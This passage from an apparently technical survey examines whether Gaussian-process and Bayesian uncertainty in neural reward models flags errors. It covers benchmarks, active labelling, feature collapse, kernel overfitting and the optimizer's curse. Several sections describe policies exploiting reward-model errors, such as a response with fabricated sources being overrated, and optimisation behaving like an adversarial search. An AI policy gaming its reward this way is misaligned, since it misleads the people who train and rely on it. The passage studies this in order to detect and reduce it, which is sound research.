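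where g(a) is the gradient, the list of rates at which the reward of a changes as each weight changes. Everything said about the linear head now holds with g(a) in place of z(a). The kernel is g(a)ᵀg(b)/λ, and the variance is g(a)ᵀH⁻¹g(a), with H built from differences between gradients. Two responses count as similar if the same small changes to the weights would move both rewards in the same direction. For a linear head, the gradient with respect to the weights is the embedding itself, so the linear kernel is a special case.

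The gradient kernel has more unknowns than the linear one, so it takes more data to reduce the variance to zero everywhere. But H becomes very large. An adapter of rank 16 on a single 4,096-by-4,096 layer has 131,072 weights, so H would have about 17 billion entries, and developers must approximate it as well. *RewardUQ* cites work by Yang and colleagues that applies Laplace's approximation to such an adapter, which a later section covers.

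Xu and colleagues use a spectral-normalised Gaussian process layer, which approximates a squared exponential kernel instead. Their network reads a prompt and both responses as one text and produces a single embedding h of 4,096 numbers for the pair. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. It is there to keep distances between embeddings meaningful, and Xu and colleagues apply it only in the network's last block. The embedding then passes through D = 4,096 random features,

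φⱼ(h) = √(2/D) cos(ωⱼᵀh + bⱼ).

The entries of ωⱼ are draws from a standard Gaussian, bⱼ is a random angle, and both stay fixed during training. For two embeddings h and h′ at distance d, averaging 2 cos(ωᵀh + b) cos(ωᵀh′ + b) over b gives cos(ωᵀ(h − h′)), and averaging this over ω gives exp(−d²/2). The inner product φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) is therefore close to a squared exponential kernel with length-scale 1, so a Bayesian linear head on φ behaves approximately like a Gaussian process with that kernel.

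The uncertainty score is √(1 + 10v), where v is the posterior variance of the predicted reward difference. Because the model scores pairs, its predictions do not have the undetermined offset that single rewards have. Subtracting two rewards would give a variance near zero when a response is compared with a near-copy of itself, but scoring pairs does not guarantee this.

The approximation gets worse far from the data, where the warning matters most. With an exact squared exponential kernel, the variance there returns to its prior value, about 1,000 with the settings that Xu and colleagues report. But the layer has only 4,096 unknown weights, and they trained it on 13,532 examples (6,766 comparisons, each in both orders). If the features of these examples pointed in random directions, the variance for an entirely new pair would be about 2. Each example would correlate only slightly with the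 new pair, by chance, but together the examples would remove nearly all of its prior variance.

Some reward models produce a confidence value without any such calculation. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a network to output a preference probability and a concentration, which is high when the network is confident. They prove that the loss for a single labelled pair is smallest at a concentration that depends only on the prior, a penalty setting and the number of example comparisons in the prompt. With a uniform prior, a penalty setting of 1 and eight examples, that concentration is 10 for every pair, familiar or not. This loss therefore does not directly train the network to report low confidence on unfamiliar responses.

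### The linear head against ensembles

*RewardUQ* compares the Bayesian linear head with three other methods: an ensemble of 20 small neural heads on a shared frozen network, an ensemble of eight adapters, and random dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and measures how much its output varies. The starting networks were general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion, which came from the same family but had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Each method was trained on three datasets in turn: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). The final test was RewardBench, a standard collection of response pairs on chat, safety and reasoning.

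The main measure classes a prediction as confident when the reward intervals of the two responses do not overlap. It then rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

score = C / (A + 0.2(1 − A)) − E / ((1 − A) + 0.2A),

where A is the accuracy, C is the share of all predictions that are confident and correct, and E is the share that are confident and wrong.

The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but trailed the ensemble of small heads on UltraFeedback, the dataset used to tune every method. Both methods that rely on frozen embeddings did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model than from a general model. With a general model, they did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout, which can adjust the network's internal features. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

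This score depends heavily on accuracy, so it is a poor guide to whether the uncertainty finds errors. The table shows three ways a model with 80% accuracy might assign its confidence.

| Confident on | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| half of its correct predictions, a fifth of its wrong ones | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| half of both | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
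| everything | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A model that is always confident scores better than one whose uncertainty identifies errors. The tuning procedure also required low calibration error, which discourages always-confident models but doesn't rule them out. So the large advantage of the Skywork networks may come partly from better predictions rather than better uncertainty, and the paper finds that they were more accurate.

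The intervals also differ from those given by the Gaussian process posterior. To save computation, *RewardUQ* leaves out the weights wᵢ in H, which is equivalent to setting them all to 1, although none can exceed 0.25. In the example with two features, this lowers the standard deviation along the well-covered feature from 0.20 to 0.10. It also means that the labels have no effect on the uncertainty once the embeddings are fixed. The interval for each reward extends only half a standard deviation to either side, so it would contain the true value 38% of the time if the posterior were correct. The intervals for dropout and for the ensemble of small heads extend two standard deviations to either side.

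The paper bounds a preference probability by subtracting the lower end of one reward interval from the upper end of the other. This ignores the covariance of the two rewards, so the range can be far too wide, as in the first section's example. The calibration measure for these bounds would not reveal the problem, because it penalises only bounds that are too narrow. A model that gave every preference probability a range from 0 to 1 would have a calibration error of zero. The intervals could therefore be too wide to be useful, even though the reported errors are typically below 0.04.

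### Accuracy at different levels of uncertainty

Xu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the uncertainty finds errors. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the Gaussian process layer on HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of human comparisons, and tested it on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which has 11,943 pairs. Adding the layer hardly affected accuracy, which was 87.3% on RewardBench, compared with 87.7% for an ordinary version.

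On both benchmarks, accuracy fell moderately as uncertainty rose. Xu and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻²⁹ and 10⁻¹³⁶, but with so many pairs, rank correlations of about −0.2 are enough to produce p-values that small. RM-Bench also forms nine pairs from each of its 1,327 prompts, so its pairs are not independent.

The uncertainty was also higher on the two benchmarks than on HelpSteer2's training and validation pairs. The gap remained when Xu and colleagues compared pairs with similar predicted reward differences, so it is not due only to the benchmarks having more pairs with small differences.

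They then sent the most uncertain pairs to a stronger judge, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
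| | 100% | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| | 100% | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, judging only the most uncertain quarter of the pairs achieved about two-thirds of the improvement from judging all of them. The judge spent longer on uncertain pairs, which suggests that they were harder, but choosing pairs by uncertainty still beat choosing them at random when running time was equal. In about 540 seconds, the judge could process either the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs, which gave 90.6% accuracy, or a random 42.5%, which gave 89.1%.

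Some of this advantage may come from identifying harder topics rather than individual errors. Without the judge, the reward model scored 91.2% on RM-Bench's safety questions but only 59.5% on mathematics and 54.2% on code. An uncertainty score that was simply higher for mathematics and code would therefore beat random selection. Xu and colleagues do not report how many pairs from each topic went to the judge, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from differences between topics.

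RM-Bench's difficulty levels are more informative about bias. The benchmark amplifies differences in style, and its hard subset tests whether a reward model can detect a subtle difference in content without being misled by style. The table shows accuracy when 44.1% of all pairs went to the judge.

| Subset | Reward model alone | Random pairs sent | Most uncertain pairs sent | Judge alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
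| Easy | 87.2 | 91.0 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| Normal | 72.0 | 81.3 | 86.9 | 91.3 |
| Hard | 44.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 78.9 |

Sending the most uncertain pairs to the judge achieved 94% of the possible improvement on the easy subset, 77% on the normal one and 60% on the hard one. Random selection achieved 56%, 48% and 42%, so using the uncertainty helped least on the hard pairs. The reward model alone did worse than chance on those pairs, so style was probably misleading it systematically. This fits the earlier argument that a bias shared by many labels leaves the variance low. However, the bias may also come from the pretrained network, and the judge was weaker on hard pairs.

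The uncertainty scores are much more useful for ranking pairs than as absolute values. Only 1.9% of RewardBench pairs scored above 1.45, which corresponds to a variance of 0.11. No pair in either benchmark scored above 10, which corresponds to a variance of about 10, or 1% of the prior variance. A threshold set at half of the prior variance would therefore have flagged no pairs. Choosing a workable threshold required looking at the scores on the new data.

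Xu and colleagues also trained policies with the combined reward model and judge, sending some comparisons to the judge during reinforcement learning. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, the policy won 29.8% of comparisons against a fixed opponent when the judge handled the most uncertain pairs, about 18% of the total. It won 28.5% when the pairs were chosen at random and 28.1% with no judge, and each figure has a margin of about two points. With 6–7% of pairs judged, random selection gave 26.5%, lower than using no judge. The drop may be noise, or it may come from converting the judge's verdicts into fixed reward differences of −2, 0 or 2. Uncertainty-based selection did better than random in all three Arena-Hard comparisons, but the margins are too wide to tell how much it helped the policy.

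### Choosing which comparisons to label

Active querying is a less direct test, since a comparison can be informative even if the model already predicts its result correctly. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) has the broadest comparison of methods, testing five ways to represent uncertainty in neural reward models on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions per task. The methods included Laplace's approximation, an ensemble, dropout and the paper's own method, which keeps a Gaussian distribution over 200 directions in which the network's weights can move. This last method's updates treat the network as locally linear, so it is closely related to the gradient kernel restricted to those directions.

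All five methods did at least as well with questions chosen by expected information gain as with random ones. Under each of two simpler rules, at least one method did worse than with random questions. One rule was to ask about the pairs on which sampled reward models disagreed most, and the other was to ask about the pairs with the most uncertain label. High uncertainty alone was therefore not a reliable guide to which labels would help. The simulated labels followed the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward, so the study does not test label bias. When the labels came from crowdworkers instead, none of the methods predicted them well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between people's preferences.

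They also checked calibration on one task, with three repetitions. Their method had the smallest gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, while an actively trained ensemble had the best Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities. Both measures assess predicted preferences, so neither shows whether the reward is wrong where posterior variance is high.

The language model experiment in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* helps to separate the benefit of using variance from the other benefits of active selection. At each step, the method drew a reward function from the posterior of a Bayesian linear head and picked the response with the highest score under that function. It then chose a second response to compare with the first, favoring high variance in the predicted outcome, a high score, or a mix of the two.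 A separate reward model judged the pairs in place of human annotators. The table shows accuracy on new comparisons.

| Choice of rival | 1,400 comparisons | 3,500 comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest variance | 0.596 | 0.587 |
| Equal mixture | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| High score | 0.593 | 0.635 |
| Random pair | 0.561 | 0.549 |

All the active rules beat random pairs, but choosing the rival by variance was not clearly better than choosing it by score, and it was worse with more comparisons. The paper suggests that exploration matters less once the model has become accurate. However, the larger experiment was run only once, and two of the rows got worse with more data, so some of the differences are probably random. Much of the gain over random pairs may come from picking one strong response each time, which depends only slightly on uncertainty.

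With modern language models, active selection may not even beat random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random selection with a rule that first selects for high policy uncertainty and then filters by the difference in predicted reward, using the same number of labels for both. It notes that responses sampled from a strong current policy may already be varied and relevant enough to leave active selection little to improve. Neither this paper nor *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a Gaussian process to estimate uncertainty. *ActiveUltraFeedback* selects comparisons using an epistemic neural network, a single network built to represent many possible reward functions.

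### Deliberately biased preference data

The RewardBench tests involve ordinary benchmark shift, where the prompts and responses come from different sources than the training data. RM-Bench amplifies a style bias in the test pairs but does not change the training data. None of these studies deliberately biased the preference data and then checked whether a Gaussian process's uncertainty rose on the resulting errors. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) observes that active methods usually select comparisons to reduce labelling costs or uncertainty, improve exploration, or remove difficult examples. Its own method instead selects pairs of equally good responses by how much they would reduce the model's reliance on misleading features.

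Two other papers built biased preference data, but neither used it to test Gaussian process uncertainty. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained reward models to find the odd one out among five foods. Within each training set, four items always came from one category, such as fruit, so picking the item that wasn't a fruit worked as well as picking the odd one out. On lists from other categories, the standard reward model was often no better than guessing.

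A Bayesian linear head could give a warning here. Suppose "odd one out" and "not a fruit" are two features, each with a prior weight variance of 1. In training, the right answer has both features and the wrong answers have neither, so even unlimited comparisons determine only the sum of the two weights. In a list of four vegetables and a dessert, every item is "not a fruit", so the prediction depends on the "odd one out" weight alone. The variance of that weight is still 0.5, while the variance of predictions on the training lists is zero. But if the embedding barely represents "odd one out", the new lists look nearly identical under the kernel, and the head gives little warning.

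*ABC-Align* (2026) uses a synthetic bias that a linear head's uncertainty would not reveal. Each response has 20 random features, the true reward is w*ᵀx, and a biased teacher labels pairs according to (w* + μv)ᵀx, where v is a random direction of length 1 and μ sets the strength of the bias. If the teacher labeled 10,000 random pairs with μ = 1 and its choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, the head's standard deviation for a typical reward difference would be about 0.2, while the typical error would be about 1.4. The pairs cover every direction in the feature space, so the head would have relevant training data for every response. Doubling μ would double the error and leave the standard deviation almost unchanged.

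## Where do the prior and kernel assumptions fail in neural reward models?

The posterior variance of a Gaussian process is right on average if the modeller chooses the correct kernel before seeing the data. In a neural reward model, training shapes the network's internal features, which determine the kernel. Unlike with a kernel fixed in advance, biased preference data can therefore change which responses look familiar to the model.

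### Wide networks and Gaussian processes

Neural networks and Gaussian processes have an exact link, but it holds only in the limit of infinite width. Take a network with one hidden layer of n units,

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ vⱼ φ(uⱼᵀx),

where uⱼ holds the weights into unit j, vⱼ is the weight out of it, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. If all the weights are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, the output is a sum of n independent terms with mean zero. By the central limit theorem, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as n grows. The untrained network is then a draw from a Gaussian process with kernel

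k(x, x′) = E[φ(uᵀx) φ(uᵀx′)].

*Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) derived the kernel of the neural network Gaussian process for networks with many layers, and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proved convergence to a Gaussian process for fully connected networks of any fixed depth. The 2017 paper also used these kernels to classify digits and small photographs, and found that the Gaussian process's uncertainty correlated strongly with the errors of trained networks.

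A second kernel describes training. It is the gradient kernel from the previous section, without the factor 1/λ:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)ᵀ∇f(x′).

When gradient descent corrects an error at x′, the output at x changes in proportion to the neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′). In the infinite-width limit, Θ stays constant throughout training. As a result, the prediction of a network trained to convergence on squared error, averaged over random starting weights, is Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y, where X is the training inputs and y their scores. This is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with kernel Θ and no noise. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) builds on this result.

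Only the mean matches. The spread among networks trained from different random starts depends on both kernels, so it is generally not the posterior variance under Θ. Reward models also train on comparisons instead of scores, and they start from pretrained weights.

The most important departure from these assumptions is that finite networks learn features. In the infinite limit, each weight moves so little during training that the hidden features stay fixed. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that theorems for this regime may explain convergence without explaining feature learning. In a finite network, the features shift towards whatever helps predict the labels, and the kernel shifts with them. A developer can measure this shift by computing the gradient inner products for a sample of responses before and after reward training. If they change a lot, the final kernel depends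 heavily on the labels, and a variance computed from it omits uncertainty about the kernel itself.

### A feature that never varied

Suppose the true reward is a − 3b, where a measures useful detail and b counts fabricated sources. Annotators have scored 100 responses, all with b = 0. Half have a = 1 and an average score of 1, and the other half have a = −1 and an average score of −1. The noise variance is 1. Optimisation then produces a response with a = 1 and b = 2, whose true reward is −5. The table compares three models, each with unit prior variance on its weights or rewards.

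| Model | Predicted reward | Standard deviation | Error in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder that keeps only a, with a linear head | 0.99 | 0.10 | 60 |
| Linear kernel on a and b | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.0 |
| Squared exponential kernel on a and b, length-scale 1 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 5.2 |

The encoder that keeps only a cannot distinguish this response from one with no fabricated sources, so both get the same reward and the same small uncertainty. The linear kernel on the raw features makes the same prediction, but the data don't constrain the weight on b. That weight keeps its prior variance of 1, so the standard deviation at b = 2 is at least 2 no matter how much data there is on a. The squared exponential kernel's prediction is off by more standard deviations, but it is well below the 0.98 predicted for the response without fabrications, so a policy would gain no reward by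 fabricating sources.

Weight decay alone is unlikely to erase a feature such as b from a reward model that starts from a pretrained network. While b is 0 in every training response, the weights that multiply it have no effect on the loss, so only weight decay changes them, shrinking them slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, 50,000 steps leave such a weight at 0.7% of its starting value. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, which is closer to a short fine-tuning run, it keeps 99.9%. The risk of losing b is greater if the pretrained embedding barely represents it, or if the training objective favours merging responses.

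A reward model trained on comparisons can fail to learn the effect of b even when b varies across the dataset. If the two responses in every pair have the same number of fabricated sources, b cancels from every reward difference.

Testing on held-out preference data will not reveal the problem, because b does not vary there either. A developer can instead write pairs of answers that differ only in b and check whether a simple classifier can recover b from the embedding. If the classifier fails, the encoder has lost the feature. If it succeeds but the variance of the reward difference within the pairs is still low, the problem is in the prior or the approximation on top of the encoder.

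### Feature collapse

An encoder may also map inputs that look nothing like the training data to the features of familiar inputs. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) call this feature collapse in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. A Gaussian process on these features then gives the unfamiliar inputs low variance, so the variance doesn't flag responses that the training data doesn't support.

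Their remedy is to constrain the encoder h so that, for all inputs x and x′,

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖,

with L₁ above zero. The lower bound is the one that prevents collapse. To get it, they combine spectral normalisation with residual layers, which add their input to their output and so compute x + g(x). If g stretches distances by at most a factor c, the triangle inequality gives L₁ = 1 − c and L₂ = 1 + c. Spectral normalisation is there to keep c small.

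Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained classifiers on small photographs of objects, then measured the probability that a random photograph of a house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random photograph of an object. For one Gaussian process method, this probability was 0.498 without the constraint, no better than chance, and 0.959 with it. For another, the constraint raised it from 0.876 to 0.958. The unconstrained models still classified about 94% of objects correctly, so the problem was hard to detect from their accuracy.

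The constraint probably accounts for only part of the improvement. The constrained models also used a different network architecture, and that architecture with an ordinary output layer already reached 0.932. The mathematical guarantee is also weaker in practice. Van Amersfoort and colleagues allowed a stretch factor c of 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but this makes the lower bound 1 − c negative, so it rules nothing out.

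With language models, nobody knows which distance between texts the encoder should preserve, either. An encoder that preserved word-level distances would keep a negated answer close to the original. Xu and colleagues also apply spectral normalisation only to the linear output layer in their reward model's transformer blocks. This does not limit how far the other layers in a block can stretch distances, so it does not guarantee the lower bound. The model's uncertainty did rise on unfamiliar benchmarks, so the encoder had not merged everything unfamiliar with the training data, but this does not show what happens to a feature that never varied in the training comparisons.

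Recent assessments of the spectral-normalised layer are fairly positive. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) rates it as equal to an ensemble at detecting unfamiliar inputs, although in the house-number test an ensemble of five scored 0.967 against its 0.940. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, compared 17 methods on tables of real inputs with synthetic targets, so that the correct posterior was available. They judged each method's epistemic uncertainty against the prediction's expected squared error,

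correct posterior variance + (correct posterior mean − prediction)².

The spectral-normalised method was one of the two that came closest to the truth. Most methods tracked the first term better than the sum, so they missed errors caused by the predictor's bias. In the example with fabricated sources, if the linear prior on a and b is correct, the first term is 4.01 and the second is 0, but the encoder that discards b gives a variance of 0.01.

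Another possible remedy is to use more than the last layer. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Kim, 2025) gives each layer of an image classifier its own kernel and combines them. In a reward model, an earlier layer may retain a feature that the last layer has lost, so that layer's kernel could still mark a response with that feature as unfamiliar.

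### Learned kernels and the marginal likelihood

Deep kernel learning places a Gaussian process on a network's features and trains the network by maximising the marginal likelihood. Its early proponents expected the complexity penalty in the marginal likelihood to prevent overfitting. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) found in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* that maximising the marginal likelihood can cause worse overfitting than ordinary training.

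They first multiply the kernel and the noise by a common factor s². At the best value of s², the data-fit term equals −n/2 whatever the features are. They conclude that training improves the objective mainly by reducing the complexity penalty, which is smallest when all the training points are highly correlated.

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that the best s² itself depends on the features. Substituting it back gives

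−(n/2) log(yᵀA⁻¹y / n) − ½ log|A| + constant,

where A is the covariance matrix of the scores before scaling by s². The first term still measures how well the features fit the scores.

For two noise-free scores that both equal 1 and have prior correlation ρ, this objective is ½ log((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) plus a constant, so it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. If the scores are 1 and −1, the log term changes sign and correlation lowers the objective. Wilson and colleagues are therefore right that data fit restrains correlation. But a flexible network can map responses with equal scores close together while keeping the others apart, and this raises the objective however much those responses differ in other ways.

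When the kernel's correlations are too high, the Gaussian process assigns low uncertainty to responses that the preference data doesn't support. A correlation of 0.99 with a response whose reward is known leaves only 2% of the prior variance. In a toy problem with 200 data points, Ober and colleagues found correlations near 1 across the whole input range and a jagged fit that extrapolated wildly.

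They also predicted people's ages from photographs. The objective in the table is a per-photograph lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. Higher is better for both the objective and the test log-likelihood.

| Training method | Objective | Test error | Test log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network and Gaussian process together, batches of 100 | 1.03 | 0.38 | −4.7 |
| The same, batches of 200 | 1.43 | 0.34 | −10.4 |
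| Network frozen, batches of 200 | 0.75 | 0.23 | −5.4 |
| Weights sampled from an approximate posterior, batches of 100 | not given | 0.16 | 0.4 |

Larger batches improved the objective and slightly reduced the prediction error, but the test log-likelihood got worse because the predicted uncertainty became too small for the remaining errors. Each figure averages only three runs, and the log-likelihood for the frozen network has a standard error of 4.8. Sampling the network's weights instead of fixing them at their best values worked much better, but it requires many versions of the network at prediction time.

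Wilson and colleagues accept that overfitting can occur, and suggest freezing a pretrained network, adding weight decay, or maximising a conditional marginal likelihood, which scores how well the model predicts some of the data given the rest. Iwata and Kumagai (2023), in *Meta-Learning to Calibrate Gaussian Processes with Deep Kernels for Regression Uncertainty Estimation*, learn a correction from many related tasks. In their illustration, the uncorrected intervals were too wide, so a learned kernel can raise false alarms as well as hide errors. Their correction uses only the encoder's features of a response, so it cannot distinguish two responses to which the encoder gives the same features.

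This failure probably matters less for the language reward models in the previous section. The linear head in *RewardUQ* uses frozen embeddings, while Xu and colleagues train with an ordinary classification loss and compute the covariance afterwards. A developer who does train the network by marginal likelihood should track the log-likelihood of held-out comparisons. If that falls while the training objective improves, the kernel is overfitting. This check works only for responses similar to the held-out ones.

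### One peak of the posterior

Laplace's approximation describes the posterior by its curvature at a single peak. With a linear head on fixed features, the posterior has only one peak, and the main problem is the understated variance from the first section's example. The approximation can be much worse when it covers weights inside the network.

Suppose the number of fabricated sources affects the reward through two weights in succession:

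r = a + u·v·b,

where u and v have independent standard Gaussian priors. All the training data have b = 0, so the posterior for u and v is the same as the prior and peaks at u = v = 0. The gradient of the reward is v·b with respect to u, and u·b with respect to v. Both are zero at the peak. The gradient kernel from the previous section therefore gives b no variance at all. The exact posterior gives the product u·v a variance of 1, so the standard deviation at b = 2 is 2, as with the linear kernel on the raw features.

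Short training makes the result less extreme but also arbitrary, because the uncertainty about fabricated sources then depends on when the developer stopped training the reward model. For example, if the pretrained weights were u = v = 0.5 and training ended before they had shrunk, the same calculation at those weights would give a standard deviation of 1.41.

A network's posterior can also have several separate peaks, each corresponding to a different explanation of the labels. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* notes that the spectral-normalised Gaussian process does not capture uncertainty between these peaks. A developer can check for it by training several reward models from different starting points and comparing their reward differences on the same pairs. If the models disagree where the Laplace variance is low, the approximation has missed something. Agreement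 is weaker evidence, because all the models may have ignored the same feature. For a head with a few hundred weights, sampling from the exact posterior and comparing the variances directly is also practical. The evidence from language models is indirect, since comparisons between a Laplace head and ensembles usually change the trainable features as well as the approximation.

### Equal priors on uneven embeddings

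The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* gives every weight the same prior variance, which makes sense if every direction in the embedding varies on a similar scale. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) points out that the training data determine a language model's posterior only in a small subspace of its weights, while the prior determines the rest. If the same is true of a reward head, the prior largely determines the variance of responses that the training data don't cover.

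Language model embeddings are spread very unevenly across directions. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes hidden states on familiar inputs as lying in a narrow cone. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) measured this unevenness in the token embeddings of six recent models and found it about 60 times as strong in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most uneven model. It also cites earlier work in which the dominant directions of word embeddings reflected word frequency rather than meaning.

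Suppose answers typically differ by 10 units along a direction that encodes formatting and by 0.1 along one that encodes factual accuracy. With unit prior variance on each weight, the reward change has a prior standard deviation of about 10 points for a typical formatting difference and about 0.1 for a typical accuracy difference. If the comparisons never varied either one, training leaves these standard deviations unchanged. Harmless formatting changes then cause false alarms, while a factual error that should lower the reward by one point gets a standard deviation of only 0.1. The low uncertainty gives no warning of that error, even though it is ten standard deviations in size.

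The narrow cone also inflates the covariance between rewards. If every embedding contains the same mean vector of length 10, the linear kernel with unit prior variance adds 100 to the covariance of every pair of responses. This is the arbitrary constant from the first section, and it can dominate the variance of individual rewards. Subtracting the mean embedding removes this constant.

A developer could also rescale every direction to unit variance, and a broad sample of unlabelled responses is a better basis for this than biased preference data. A direction that barely varies in the biased data gets a huge multiplier, which may give a useful warning if the direction encodes a missing kind of answer but gives false alarms if it is mostly noise. Even with a broad sample, more uniform embeddings are not always better, and *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text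 Embeddings* (2025) concludes that the best degree of uniformity may depend on the task. A direct test is to compare the variances of the reward differences produced by small edits that matter, such as changing a number in a calculation, with those produced by large edits that do not, such as reformatting a list.

A linear head's standard deviation is also proportional to the length of the embedding. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that image classifiers tend to give unfamiliar inputs shorter feature vectors in their later layers. If the length halves and the direction stays the same, the standard deviation halves too, and the input looks more familiar than it should. Many language models normalise the final embedding to a roughly constant length, which should limit this effect.

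### No return to a prior mean

Far from its data, a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel returns to its prior mean, but a standard reward model need not. Training minimises the loss on the available comparisons, so the rewards for other responses depend on the architecture and the starting weights.

Ziomek and colleagues proved that for a broad class of infinitely wide networks, some training sets produce predictions that grow without limit away from the data. A single layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread, keeps the predictions bounded. In their toy experiments, networks without it continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it levelled off. Language models typically contain many normalisation layers, so unlimited growth is probably not the main concern. But bounded predictions can still level off at a high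 reward for a bad response.

More encouragingly, Kang and colleagues found that predictions across eight datasets, including one of product reviews, tended to move towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was often close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the overall frequency of each class, which is suitably cautious.

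With comparison data, however, no single constant is best, because every constant reward gives each comparison a probability of one half and therefore the same Bradley-Terry loss. A reward model could revert to a value above its typical reward for good answers, and optimisation would then favour unfamiliar responses. The ensembles of small heads in *RewardUQ* are trained with a penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which makes zero the best constant and keeps typical rewards near zero. A developer could add the same penalty to other reward models.

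Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead the network. Optimising a policy resembles an adversarial search because it looks for responses with unusually high scores, so a test on randomly chosen strange responses would be too easy. A developer could instead generate many off-topic or garbled answers, keep the ones with the highest rewards, and compare each with an ordinary answer to the same prompt. If the strange answer gets the higher reward and the variance of the reward difference is low, the reward model has overrated that answer without giving any warning.

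## Does penalising uncertainty prevent overoptimisation?

A developer can subtract a penalty from each response's predicted reward, with a larger penalty where the reward model is more uncertain, and optimise the policy against the result. In most experiments this delays or reduces overoptimisation. But a reward model with a correct prior would not need a penalty, and a penalty based on posterior variance has almost no effect on errors that many labels share.

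### The optimizer's curse

As the first section showed, choosing the response with the highest predicted reward favours overrated responses. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. The effect occurs even when each estimate alone is unbiased. If three responses all have a true reward of 0, and their estimates have independent errors with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The overestimate shrinks as the true values of the alternatives move further apart, which Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected their simulation results. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found that 53 of 55 papers on data-driven decisions in *Management Science* evaluated policies with a model-based method that is too optimistic for this reason.

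Smith and Winkler recommend putting a prior on the true values and ranking the alternatives by their posterior means. This works because a correct posterior mean equals the expected true reward, even for the response that scores highest. The data determine which response that is, so selecting it adds no bias.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove the same equality for any policy that learns about the rewards only from the comparisons. Allowing the policy to move further from the reference policy only adds options, so the highest achievable posterior mean cannot fall. If the posterior is correct, the expected true reward cannot fall either, so overoptimisation does not happen on average.

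For example, suppose true rewards follow a standard Gaussian distribution. A reward model's raw estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the 99% of responses that are supported and 5 on the 1% that are unsupported. The posterior mean multiplies a raw estimate by 1/(1 + 0.2²) = 0.96 for a supported response and by 1/(1 + 5²) = 0.04 for an unsupported one. The table shows averages for best-of-n sampling.

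| n | Raw estimate of the winner | True reward of that winner | True reward when choosing by posterior mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.8 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 12.8 | 0.5 | 3.8 |

Choosing by raw estimate produces overoptimisation, because unsupported responses win more often as n grows. Choosing by posterior mean avoids it without any penalty.

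### Reasons to penalise anyway

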